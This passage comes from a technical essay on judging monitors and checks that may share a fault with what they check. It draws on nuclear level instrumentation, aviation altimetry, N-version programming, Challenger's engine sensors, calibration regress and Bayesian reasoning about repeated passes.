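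In July 1992 the owner of Millstone 1 told the NRC that the error after a rapid loss of pressure could reach 15 to 20 feet. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-54* (1992) called this an upper bound from a conservative analysis. A boiling water reactor owners' group put the limit at 4 inches for legs installed as the manufacturer recommended. The estimates differed by a factor of at least 45, although they rested on different assumptions about the installation.

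A month later, in Generic Letter 92-04, *Resolution of the Issues Related to Reactor Vessel Water Level Instrumentation* (1992), the NRC accepted continued operation for the time being. The NRC expected the automatic safety systems to start before the pressure fell far enough to cause large errors. After that, operators would have other indications, such as containment pressure, and instructions to flood the vessel if they could not determine the level.

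The agency also relied on differences between the channels. Each plant had two or four reference legs, and the gas in each depended on its leaks and its shape. The agency therefore considered a "common mode, common magnitude" error unlikely and expected operators to see the readings disagree. In the notation used earlier, the NRC accepted that *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> could both be large, but thought they would probably differ.

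That was a reasonable argument about whether people would notice, but it did not show that the automatic systems would work. Comparing the channels misses errors only when they are similar, but large errors can disable the low-level trip even when they differ. For example, errors of 32 and 50 inches would produce an obvious 18-inch mismatch, yet both channels could still fail to signal a low level.

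On 21 January 1993, operators at WNP-2, a reactor in Washington State, were cooling and depressurizing the plant normally after a shutdown. According to documents enclosed with an NRC letter (1994), at least two of the four narrow-range level channels jumped briefly as gas moved through their reference legs. Channels B and C each had errors of 4 to 7 inches that lasted about a minute. At a lower pressure, channel C read 32 inches too high and took about two hours to recover fully. The plant's staff estimated that gas had displaced about 40 percent of the water in channel C's reference leg. They found leaking fittings on the leg, which may have let more gas build up.

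The event supported part of the NRC's 1992 argument, because the large error appeared on one channel and the operators noticed it. It also contradicted the expectation that a gradual loss of pressure would produce only a small error. Above all, it drew attention to a safety function that the earlier analysis had not covered.

During a cooldown, water circulates through a separate system to remove the remaining heat. If that system leaks, a low-level signal should close its valves before too much water drains from the vessel. WNP-2's owner concluded that errors like those it had seen could have kept the valves from closing in time. Earlier analyses had assumed that the accident began near full pressure. The calculation, the operating procedures and the judgement that interim operation was acceptable were all based on that assumption, so their agreement was no evidence that a cooldown was safe.

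In May 1993, the owners' group reported how an error in the level reading could prevent a trip entirely. Each instrument connects to the vessel at a fixed point, and its reading stops falling once the water drops below that point. If the reading is too high by more than the distance from the trip setpoint down to the connection, it will never reach the setpoint, even if the vessel empties. The group assumed a 30-inch error on every channel, which was enough to prevent the trip in most designs. It considered equal errors on every reference leg unlikely but did not rule out losing all the channels together.

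The group still found no substantial safety hazard. In its worst case, operators would have about 17 minutes to stop the leak or add water before the core might be damaged. The NRC was less satisfied with relying on the operators. On 28 May 1993, the NRC's *Bulletin 93-03* (1993) asked owners to take these steps:

- within 15 days, watch all the level instruments more closely, restrict valve changes and maintenance that could drain the vessel, and warn operators about misleading readings
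- by 30 July, train operators further on losing water during hot shutdown
- at the next cold shutdown beginning after 30 July, modify the equipment to make the level channels highly reliable

The bulletin did not strictly require these actions, but owners had to report what they would do and justify any alternative. It covered all boiling water reactors except Millstone 1, which already had a fix, and Big Rock Point, whose instruments did not have the problem. According to the NRC, 21 of the 36 affected units had completed the changes by April 1994, and another eight were shut down and would complete them before restarting.

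### Testing whether a check is independent

An operator can test a check's independence by picking a possible fault and tracing its effects through the check to predict the result. If the check would show the same result for a healthy channel, a pass is not evidence against that fault. The operator should make this prediction before looking at the actual result, because a reassuring number makes it tempting to stop tracing.

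| Possible fault | Check | What the check would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tape over the static ports | Altitude from the controller | The same false altitude |
| Tape over the static ports | Radio altimeter | The true height, if the aircraft is low enough |
| A broken altimeter display | Altitude from the controller | The correct altitude |
| Gas in one reference leg | Another instrument on the same leg | The same kind of error |
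| Gas in one reference leg | An instrument on another leg | A different level, unless that leg has lost as much water |
| Oil loss in several transmitters | Channel check | Agreement, if they drift together |
| Oil loss in several transmitters | Temperature of steam and water in equilibrium | A boiling point that does not match the readings |

The controller's altitude appears in two rows with opposite results, as a good check of a cockpit display and a useless check of the static ports. An operator therefore has to ask whether a check is independent of each fault that would matter.

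Tracing can also show that a check is only partly independent. The French pilots compared their expected and actual times of reaching flight level 180 and found a one-minute difference. A clock does not depend on air pressure, but they judged their arrival by an altimeter, which does. The captain's display showed a climb of nearly 17,000 feet in about 14 minutes, or about 1,200 feet a minute. At that rate, an altimeter reading 2,500 feet too high would make them appear to arrive only about two minutes early. The timing check could have revealed a huge error, but it was a poor way to detect this one.

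The method works only for faults that someone thinks to name. To find others, the operator can list everything the channel and the check have in common, such as pipes, power supplies, software, test equipment, staff and assumptions, and ask what would happen if each were wrong. This would have shown the Aeroperú crew that the altitude on the radar screen came from their own transponder. Such tracing is much easier at a desk than in a cockpit full of alarms, so airlines and power stations need to do most of it in advance and put the results in their procedures.

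Sometimes an operator can remove the suspected fault and see whether the reading changes. After the January event, WNP-2's owner planned to refill the reference legs with water during each cooldown. If refilling a leg makes its level reading fall while the true level stays constant, the leg was probably missing water. If the reading doesn't change, that explanation becomes less likely, provided the water could reach any empty part of the leg.

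### Diversity and its limits

The usual remedy for a shared failure mode is diversity, or using channels or checks that work in different ways. They can differ in any of the respects listed earlier, but the difference has to be at the point where the fault enters. At Millstone 1, the automatic safety systems were triggered by level instruments of a different design, made by Yarway. The plant's owner told the NRC that the gas problem would affect the instruments that the operators read but not the Yarway instruments.

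A diverse check can be simple. WNP-2's owner also sent staff to look for leaks in the cooling system's pump room every hour during shutdown cooling. Looking for water on the floor does not depend on the reference legs.

Equipment can look diverse and still share the part that fails. Aeroperú's standby altimeter was a conventional instrument that did not need the air data computers, so it could have kept working if they had failed. But it still took its air through static ports that were covered with tape.

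Diverse instruments also tend to measure slightly different things, which makes their disagreements harder to interpret. Early in the Aeroperú flight, the controller gave a ground speed of 310 knots while the crew read an airspeed of 230. At the 12,000 feet shown on their altimeters, an indicated 230 knots corresponds to about 275 knots through the air. A 35-knot tailwind would have explained the remaining difference, so the mismatch was only a weak warning.

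Later, the indicated airspeed was 370 knots and the ground speed about 220. At the altitude shown on the altimeters, those speeds would have required a headwind of roughly 200 knots. The independent evidence had become very strong, but by then the crew was also dealing with stall and terrain warnings.

A backup signal may cover some accidents and not others. If a pipe breaks inside a boiling water reactor's containment, the rising pressure can start emergency cooling even if the level channels are wrong. A pipe leak outside the containment may not raise the pressure inside, so the operators cannot count on that signal. In 1992 the NRC had good reason to credit diverse signals for the accidents it examined, but the cooldown leak at WNP-2 was a different case.

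People also have to know which instrument to trust when diverse instruments disagree. After its 2022 incident, the French jet's operator wrote a procedure telling pilots to compare their altimeters with satellite altitude. The pilots in 2025 said they had never learned it, and the checklist for the altitude warning did not mention it. The captain tried to find the satellite altitude, which was available on the aircraft as a diverse check, but he mistakenly read a pressure altitude from the navigation unit and thought he had made the check.

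Adding equipment can also create new shared faults. Most owners of boiling water reactors chose to solve the gas problem by continuously feeding water into the reference legs from the system that drives the control rods. Engineers at Susquehanna then found that closing a certain valve would raise a leg to the pressure of the water supply, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-89* (1993). Every instrument on that leg would then show a falsely low water level and a falsely high reactor pressure, which could shut down the reactor and open all its relief valves.

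Susquehanna's owner physically disabled the valves so that nobody could close them by mistake. At LaSalle, engineers moved the water's entry point to the reactor side of the valve, so closing the valve could no longer pressurise the instruments. Dresden and Quad Cities kept the original arrangement and relied on administrative controls to keep the valve open.

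## How much a passed check proves, and when to stop relying on the channel

The pressurizer crew has a passed functional test and a failed comparison for the same channel. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to work out how far each result should move the crew's confidence in the channel. The change depends on how much more or less often a healthy channel would produce that result than a degraded one.

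Suppose that before a check, a crew is 90 percent confident that a channel is healthy, and the only alternative is that it has degraded enough to affect its function. A healthy channel passes the check 95 percent of the time, and a degraded one 20 percent. Out of 1,000 such channels, 900 are healthy, and 855 of those pass. Of the 100 degraded channels, 20 pass. So 855 of the 875 channels that pass, or 97.7 percent, are healthy.

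Odds make the same calculation quicker:

odds after the check = odds before × (chance of the result if healthy ÷ chance of the result if degraded)

The crew starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the channel is healthy. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which gives about 43 to 1. If the channel then passes a second, independent check of the same quality, the odds rise to about 203 to 1, or 99.5 percent. A failure divides the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16, so a single failed check with no other evidence would cut the crew's confidence from 90 to 36 percent. One failure outweighs one pass here because healthy channels rarely fail, while degraded ones pass fairly often.

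### When the check shares the channel's fault

The 99.5 percent figure assumes that a degraded channel's second result does not depend on its first. Suppose instead that 30 percent of degradations make every such check pass, as the tape on Aeroperú 603 did each time the controller confirmed the plane's altitude. The other 70 percent still let each check pass one time in five.

Of the 100 degraded channels, 30 + 14 = 44 now pass the first check, and the crew's confidence after one pass is 95.1 percent. About 33 also pass the second check, which raises confidence only to 96.1 percent. Thirty of those 33 have a fault that the check always misses, so repeating it a third or fourth time would catch almost no more faults.

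Part of this loss occurs because the check is weaker, with 44 percent of degraded channels now passing it instead of 20 percent. To isolate the effect of dependence, suppose the overall pass rate stays at 20 percent, but half of those passes come from faults that always pass. One pass still gives 97.7 percent, but two passes give 98.7 percent instead of 99.5, so the remaining doubt is nearly three times as large. An operator who knew only how often degraded channels pass a single check could not tell these two cases apart.

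In a conflict, dependence matters more. Suppose check A passes and check B, which is independent of A and of equal quality, fails.

| Degradations that always pass check A | Confidence after A passes | Confidence after A passes and B fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 73% |
| 30 percent | 95.1% | 55% |
| All | 89.5% | 35% |

In the last row, A's pass adds almost nothing. B's failure alone would leave the crew at 36 percent, and A's pass moves them to 35. The functional test belongs in this row for any fault in the pressurizer's transmitter.

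### Too many passes

If 30 percent of degradations always pass, confidence peaks at 96.2 percent after three passes and then begins to fall.

| Consecutive passes | Confidence that the channel is healthy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% |
| 3 | 96.2% |
| 10 | 94.7% |
| 24 | 89.8% |
| 50 | 69.8% |
| 67 | 49.1% |

After 24 straight passes, the crew should be slightly less confident in the channel than before the first check, and after 67 they should think it more likely than not that the channel has degraded. A healthy channel fails one check in twenty, so 67 checks should have produced about three false alarms. The chance of getting none is only about 3 percent if the channel is healthy, but it is certain if a fault makes the channel pass every check.

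The decline depends on false alarms being independent. If they come from a fixed calibration error, a healthy channel either passes every time or fails every time, so a long run of passes is no longer surprising and confidence levels off at 96.6 percent. Real channels probably fall between these two cases, so the number 67 matters less than the practical conclusion that a suspiciously clean record is a reason to test the check itself, for example by giving it a known fault that it should detect.

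*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) begins with an imaginary Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element points to the correct country 70 percent of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a maker who added the element during production, and those pots test positive 90 percent of the time wherever they came from. At first, positive results make a British origin more likely. After five in a row, further positive results lower that probability, eventually back to 50 percent, because such a long run increasingly suggests a contaminated pot.

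Gunn and colleagues then apply the same model to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with witnesses. If one line-up in a hundred is biased towards the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95 percent. If only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. They also find that some analyses of tests for large prime numbers, which cryptographic systems rely on, had understated the rate of false negatives by a factor of up to 2<sup>80</sup>.

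The pot's probability returns to its starting value because contamination is equally common in both countries. In the channel example, only degraded channels have the fault that makes the check always pass, so confidence keeps falling towards zero. Gunn and colleagues also describe a case in which confidence recovers, because the test still carries some information in its failed state and enough further results will point to the right answer.

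### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often express dependence between redundant components as a beta factor, written β. It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause disabling the whole group at once. If each of two channels has a probability *q* of having failed, the chance that both have failed is approximately:

((1 − β)*q*)² + β*q*

With *q* at 1 in 100 and no common causes, the chance is 1 in 10,000. With a β of 5 percent, it rises to about 6 in 10,000, mostly because of the second term. The effect is larger for two-out-of-four voting, which fails about 4 times in a million when the channels are independent. The same β raises that rate to about 500 in a million, more than a hundred times higher. Adding channels shrinks the independent part but leaves β*q* unchanged.

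The single number β in the simple beta model cannot describe every kind of dependence. The model assumes that a common cause disables every channel in the group, but the rinse water on Flight 888T froze two sensors out of three. β also gives the chance that channels fail together, not the chance that their errors are similar enough to pass a comparison. If β is 10 percent and half of the common causes shift all the channels by about the same amount, a channel check will always miss 5 percent of degradations. Using 5 percent instead of 30 percent in the earlier example gives 97.3 percent confidence after one pass.

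### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs several versions on the same input and accepts the majority's answer. Engineers once hoped that using separate teams would keep the versions from having the same faults. Some also proposed testing programs by checking whether two versions agree, which would let them run huge numbers of cases without working out the correct answers. Both uses assume that programs written independently will fail independently.

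In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests.

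The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared every result with that of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9 percent of cases.

Two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their measured failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

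Some pairs were much worse than the average. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, written in California, failed on every one of those inputs. If their failures were independent, the two would fail together less than once in a million cases. Anyone checking version 8 against version 20 would have had no correct answer to compare with whenever version 8 failed.

The programmers had made similar mistakes without communicating. At least two of them tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is not true at limited numerical precision. About half the faults involved two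 or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

These figures probably overstate how often a comparison would have missed an error. Each program produced 241 results per case, and the researchers counted a failure if any result was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail on the same case but get different results wrong, and comparing all 241 results would reveal the difference.

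The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of outside programming experience. But the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that were also found in others. Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for this problem and that several versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts. They did not conclude that the method never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it.

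N-version programming, which involves writing the same program several times, was long used mostly in safety-critical systems because of its high cost. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap. The lower cost does not make the versions' faults independent.

### When to stop relying on the channel

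A probability alone does not tell an operator what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the channel has degraded. Let *K* be the cost of giving up a channel that is actually healthy, and *L* the cost of relying on one that has degraded, each measured against the right decision. Relying on the channel then has an expected cost of *pL*, and giving it up has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*K*. The operator should stop relying on the channel when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*, which rearranges to:

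*p* > *K*/(*K* + *L*)

If wrongly trusting a channel does 20 times as much harm as wrongly abandoning it, the operator should stop relying on it when the doubt exceeds 1/21, or 4.8 percent. In the running example, one pass leaves 2.3 percent doubt if no faults are shared, so the operator should keep relying on the channel. If 30 percent of degradations always pass the check, the same pass leaves 4.9 percent doubt, and the operator should stop.

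The margin is narrow, though, because the decision changes once more than 28 percent of degradations always pass. A second pass on the same check would also reduce the doubt to 3.9 percent and let the operator continue. A second pass from an independent check would reduce it to 1.1 percent.

The same costs determine how much more evidence is worth before deciding. With 4.9 percent doubt, giving up the channel at once has an expected cost of 0.95*K*. Running the independent check first, and relying on the channel only if the check passes, lowers the expected cost to 0.24*K*, so the check is worth up to 0.71*K*. Repeating the old check is worth only 0.17*K*, because much of the doubt concerns faults it always misses.

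With these costs, a conflict is easier to resolve than a marginal pass. When A passes and B fails, the doubt is at least 27 percent even if A is fully independent. That is far above the 4.8 percent threshold, so the operator should stop relying on the channel. A's independence would affect the decision only if the two costs were closer. Relying on the channel would be justified if *L* were less than about 2.7 times *K* with A fully independent, or less than 1.2 times *K* if A always missed 30 percent of degradations.

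*K* is small wherever a safe fallback exists. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two different programs and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long, because the aircraft could fly and land without it. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs' outputs differed. A pressurizer crew also has a safe fallback, since it can place the doubtful channel in trip. However, the crew cannot weigh consequences when deciding whether the channel is operable, so the threshold can guide only its other decisions, such as how quickly to act within the 72 hours.

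### Challenger's failing temperature sensors

On 29 July 1985, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* lost one of its three main engines on the way to orbit because of faulty temperature sensors. Less than three minutes later, a sensor on a second engine began to fail, and flight controllers had to decide whether to keep relying on the system that protected the engines.

Each engine had two sensors, A and B, measuring the discharge temperature of its high-pressure fuel turbopump. If the temperature went above a fixed limit called the redline, a computer shut the engine down before it could break apart. According to NASA's *Booster Standard Console Procedures* (2005), the readings also had qualification limits, and an engine shut down when all the sensors that still qualified were past the shutdown limit. At the time of the 1985 flight, the reasonableness limit for these sensors was 2,900 degrees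 Rankine (about 2,440°F). A sensor that failed suddenly to an absurd value would therefore be disqualified, but one that drifted slowly past the redline could look like a sensor on an engine that was really overheating.

NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) records that sensor A on engine 1 showed the first signs of failure 120 seconds after liftoff and began to drift. Sensor B apparently failed at 221 seconds. At 343 seconds, A's drifting reading crossed the redline and the engine shut down. According to the report's summary, both readings were above the redline at shutdown, which is hard to reconcile with B's apparent failure two minutes earlier. Every other measurement on the engine looked satisfactory.

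At 493 seconds, sensor B on engine 3 also drifted over its redline, while sensor A on that engine still read normally. The main engines had another 89 seconds to run. Mission control told the crew to inhibit the automatic shutdown limits, and both remaining engines fired until the planned cutoff. *Challenger* reached a lower orbit than planned, raised it with later burns and stayed up a day longer than scheduled.

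For engine 3, let *V* be the harm of losing the Shuttle and its crew. Giving up healthy sensors would matter only if the engine really overheated in the last 89 seconds. If the chance of losing the Shuttle that way was 1 in 1,000, *K* is 0.001*V*. Relying on degraded sensors would matter if sensor A also drifted over the redline and caused a false shutdown. NASA's *Flight Procedures Handbook* (1988), written after the flight, says that a second engine failure begins a contingency abort, which continues until the crew leaves the vehicle. If a false shutdown had a 1 in 10 chance of happening and a 1 in 2 chance of being fatal, *L* is 0.05*V*. *V* cancels out, leaving a threshold of about 2 percent.

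These probabilities are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If the chance of a real and fatal overheating were ten times higher, the threshold would still be only 17 percent. By then the controllers had seen three sensors of the same type go wrong within about six minutes, while no other measurement suggested that an engine was too hot. They had good reason to think the chance that the sensors were unreliable was above 17 percent.

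The same reasoning could have justified leaving the protection on while all three engines were running. The Shuttle could still reach orbit after engine 1 stopped, so a false shutdown of that engine did far less harm than a false shutdown of a second engine would have. A smaller *L* raises the threshold, so the same doubt about a sensor may not be enough to justify switching the protection off.

The failures would also have been more surprising if they were independent. The Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* reported that each engine had four temperature sensors and that three had malfunctioned on earlier launches, never two at once. Three failures among 216 sensors, twelve on each of 18 earlier flights, is a rate of 1.4 percent. If sensors failed independently at that rate, three or more of the twelve would fail on the same flight only about once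 in 2,000 flights.

The sensors had a common weakness. Rocketdyne, which built the engines, had started investigating in November 1983, after sensors gave readings of about 3,000°F in test firings. Its engineers cut open a faulty sensor and found that a fine platinum wire had snapped. They suspected vibration, but when they broke sample wires with sound waves, the breaks looked different. They then discovered that the wire weakened at 1,970°F, the temperature at which the manufacturer joined parts of the sensor body. Sensors with this defect went into the engines, so B's failure on engine 1 should also have reduced confidence in A. Under the shutdown rule, however, the decision depended on whichever sensor still qualified.

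Rocketdyne lowered the joining temperature to 1,800°F, but sensors made by the new process first flew on the next launch, a month after *Challenger*'s. NASA had planned to test them further before using them.

### Where the numbers come from

The running example uses a prior, two pass rates, a share of hidden faults and a ratio of losses, and changing any of them can change the decision.

| Change to the example | Doubt after one pass | Threshold | Decision |
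|---|---|---|---|
| None (no shared faults) | 2.3% | 4.8% | Rely |
| No shared faults, prior confidence 80% | 5.0% | 4.8% | Stop |
| 30% always pass | 4.9% | 4.8% | Stop |
| 30% always pass, prior confidence 95% | 2.4% | 4.8% | Rely |
| 30% always pass, *L* = 10*K* | 4.9% | 9.1% | Rely |

Plant staff can set the agreement criterion to give false alarms 5 percent of the time, so that healthy channels pass 95 percent of the time. They can estimate the pass rate for degraded channels from the check's coverage, which is less certain. The prior can start from failure records for similar equipment, adjusted for the channel's age and anything else already known about it. If the prior included the result of the check that the crew is about to apply, that evidence would count twice.

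The share of hidden faults is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose a plant has fully examined ten degraded channels and found that three had faults that would always pass the check. The best estimate is 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is 7 to 65 percent. In the running example, the doubt after one pass would then be between 2.9 and 7.8 percent, a range that includes the threshold. The sample is probably also biased, because faults that always pass are likely to be missing from the records.

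Data on common causes can be just as scarce. *Space Shuttle Main Engine Flight Program* reports that in one of the 75 engine launches by January 1986, an engine lost both a redline temperature sensor and its backup in flight. On its own, one event in 75 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 14.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required reliability is very high, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They also argue that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted. For example, if two programs each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, both will fail together on about one input in a trillion. Confirming a rate that low with 95 percent confidence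 would take about three trillion tests without a joint failure.

A plant can still test its own checks by taking a random sample of channels that have passed and examining them by a different method, such as a full calibration, so that hidden faults can be found and recorded. Showing that hidden faults are not a large share of all faults takes much less evidence than proving independence. If engineers examined 59 degraded channels and found that the check could have caught every one, they could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of degradations are of a kind the check always misses. But if nine in ten channels are healthy, they would have to examine about 590 channels to find 59 degraded ones, and far more if they sampled only channels that had already passed.

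## When the reference used to check the monitor is itself in doubt

A plant that uses full calibrations to test its other checks relies on the gauge its technicians bring. Someone calibrated that gauge against a better one, and the better one against a laboratory standard. If the only reason to trust each instrument is that it agreed with another, it is unclear why anyone should trust the first one in the chain.

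The problem can be set out as an argument:

1. To show that an instrument reads correctly, someone must compare its reading with the correct value.
2. People know the correct value only through an instrument.
3. That second instrument also has to be shown to read correctly, so step 1 applies to it.

The chain of comparisons then either goes on forever, returns to an instrument already in it, or stops at one that nobody has validated. In each case, validation has no sound starting point. The usual replies are objections to the first step. One is that an instrument can be tested on something other than the disputed quantity. Another is that people can learn a lot about it without knowing the correct value.

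### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins developed a version of this argument from the search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory predicts. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung a large aluminium bar that would vibrate when a wave passed. Crystals on the bar turned the vibration into an electrical signal, according to a University of Pittsburgh seminar handout. Weber reported detections from 1969 onwards. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing.

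Either Weber was wrong or the other detectors were poor. A good detector gives the right result, but the physicists disagreed about whether the right result was "waves" or "no waves". Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises the view that calibration alone cannot break the circle, but an agreement essentially external to the experiment does.

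The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists can calibrate a detector with a surrogate, a known signal that stands in for the disputed one. Weber's critics gave their bars electrostatic pulses of known energy, and their analysis detected the pulses much more efficiently than Weber's did. This test did not require assuming that gravitational waves were or were not arriving. Apart from the calibration, Franklin pointed out that some critics ran Weber's method on their own data and still found nothing, and that Weber had once reported simultaneous signals from two detectors whose clocks turned out to be about four hours apart.

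Collins replies on his Cardiff University page that one could dispute whether the electrostatic force mimics a gravitational wave. Weber could have defended his results for longer by refusing to accept that it does. He could even have rejected tests in which experimenters moved heavy masses near the bar, because the gravitational pull of a nearby mass is not a wave from far away.

Collins is right that logic would have allowed Weber to refuse. But each refusal would have committed him to a further claim, such as that a bar responds to a push from a wave but not to an electrical push of the same energy, and he would have needed a reason to believe it. The dispute between Collins and Franklin is therefore about how closely a surrogate resembles the real signal, which is partly an empirical question. The resemblance is poor for some instruments but close for a pressure transmitter, whose diaphragm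 responds to pressure whether it comes from a reactor or a technician's pump.

Physicists have since detected gravitational waves many times, with much larger instruments, and the kind of signal once in dispute now serves as a reference for calibration. EGO's *Gravitational wave detectors can now ‘auto-tune’ their signals* describes a method called Astro Calibration, which improves the data from a badly calibrated detector after the event. Essick (2022) derives the probability of each possible calibration error given the recorded data and an astrophysical signal. The calculation assumes the form of the signal, so its result is only as reliable as the theory that predicts that form.

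### Regnault's thermometers

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how early users of thermometers faced the regress. A mercury thermometer shows how far its mercury has expanded. To convert this into a temperature, its maker has to know how expansion depends on temperature, and finding that out seems to require a thermometer that already works.

In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tried to solve this problem by mixing water. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points ought to settle at 50 degrees, and he found that mercury thermometers came closest to the values he calculated. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and nobody could test that without a trusted thermometer.

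In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault checked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when their construction varied, as they must if that type gives the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass, all set to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, differed by several degrees above 300°C because each glass expanded in its own way. Air thermometers agreed closely even when Regnault changed the density of the air inside. The choice of glass mattered far less in these because air expands so much more than glass.

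Comparing instruments of the same type can rule out that type even when no one knows the true temperature. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath show 354 and 360 degrees, at least one is wrong, so using a mercury thermometer does not guarantee a correct reading.

Passing the test proves less. Suppose every air thermometer read

*y* = *x* + 0.0004*x*(100 − *x*)

where *x* is the true temperature in degrees. All of them would be right at 0 and 100, all would read 51 at a true 50, and all would agree. Regnault's comparison exposes errors that change with whatever he varied. An error common to every version of the instrument survives it.

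A channel check between four transmitters of the same model is a weaker form of this test, because all four are built the same way. Regnault would have wanted at least one transmitter with a different sensing module.

### What a failed comparison condemns

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. A physicist derives a prediction from a group of assumptions. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is false, but the experiment does not show which.

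Checking a monitor against a reference tests three assumptions together: that the monitor is accurate, that the reference is accurate, and that the assumed link between them holds. If all three are true, the readings agree to within their uncertainties. If the readings disagree by more than that, any of the three may be false. When NASA's low ozone readings disagreed with those from a trusted ground station, the station was wrong. In a pressurizer, the assumed link between temperature and pressure can fail during a rapid pressure change.

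Duhem thought that physicists settle such cases by good sense rather than logic. Often they can do better by changing one part of the check at a time. Suppose a monitor disagrees by the same amount with a second reference that relies on a different linking assumption. One fault in the monitor would explain both disagreements, but if the monitor is correct, two separate faults must happen to match. Agreement between a monitor and a reference doesn't prove that either is correct, because their errors can cancel.

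### Whether varied evidence is better

This reasoning relies on what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, that other things being equal, different kinds of evidence confirm a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of evidence of one kind. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis has exceptions.

In a simple version of their model, an instrument is reliable with probability ρ, and then it always reports the truth. Otherwise it says "yes" with probability *a*, whatever the truth is. Two "yes" reports can come from one instrument used twice or from two separate instruments. The single instrument gives stronger support when

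ρ + (1 − ρ)*a* < 1/2

An unreliable instrument that rarely gives a positive reading is unlikely to give two by chance. A second positive reading is therefore evidence that the instrument is reliable, which also makes the first reading more credible. When two separate instruments both give positive readings, each reading is less direct evidence that the other instrument is reliable.

The exception assumes that an unreliable instrument gives a random result each time. It does not cover persistent faults such as a fixed bias. The table starts from even odds on the hypothesis and a 30 percent chance that each instrument is reliable.

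| Source of two "yes" reports | Confidence if *a* = 0.1 | Confidence if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate instruments | 96.5% | 77.5% |
| One instrument, random when unreliable | 97.8% | 73.1% |
| One instrument, same answer each time when unreliable | 84.1% | 65.0% |

Repeating a measurement can therefore be the better choice if the main worry is erratic behaviour, but not if the fault persists.

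### Byron and Braidwood

Byron and Braidwood are twin nuclear plants in Illinois with two reactors each. Between 1999 and 2003 their owner, Exelon, adjusted its older flow meters to match a newer type that it believed was more accurate. The older meters had been right, so the adjustment led the reactors to run above their licensed power.

A pressurised water reactor's power is approximately the flow of feedwater into the steam generators multiplied by the heat each kilogram gains there. If the flow reading is 2 percent low, so is the calculated power. In the transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 514th Meeting* (2004), an NRC official attributes about 80 percent of the uncertainty in calculated power to this one measurement. Plants, including McGuire, adjust their neutron detectors to match the calculated power, so the detectors could not reveal a steady error in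 the flow reading.

Each feedwater pipe had a venturi, a narrow section in which the pressure falls as the flow rises. Deposits can build up in a venturi and make it read high, so the plant produces less power than its licence allows. The newer meter, CROSSFLOW, clamped onto the outside of the pipe. It sent ultrasound across the water at two points and timed how long the pattern of eddies took to travel between them. According to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), the meters were thought to be more precise than venturis and did not foul. Thirty US reactors used them.

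Exelon divided the ultrasonic flow by the venturi flow to get a correction factor, and applied it to the venturi reading. Exelon's *Byron Thermal Power Measurement* (2003) records that Byron's first corrections in service lowered the flow reading by 1.7 percent on Unit 1 and 1.6 percent on Unit 2. If the venturi was accurate, a 1.7 percent reduction made a reactor at full power appear to be at 98.3 percent, and the operators would raise its power until the display read 100.

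The first sign of trouble came before Byron had put the meters into service. In 1999 the same technique gave a correction of about 2 percent at Byron and about 1 percent at Braidwood. The two plants' electrical output also differed, and still did after both had raised their licensed power by 5 percent. Electrical output does not depend on the flow meters, so comparing it could reveal an anomaly, but it could not identify the cause because output also depends on the turbines, the condensers and much else.

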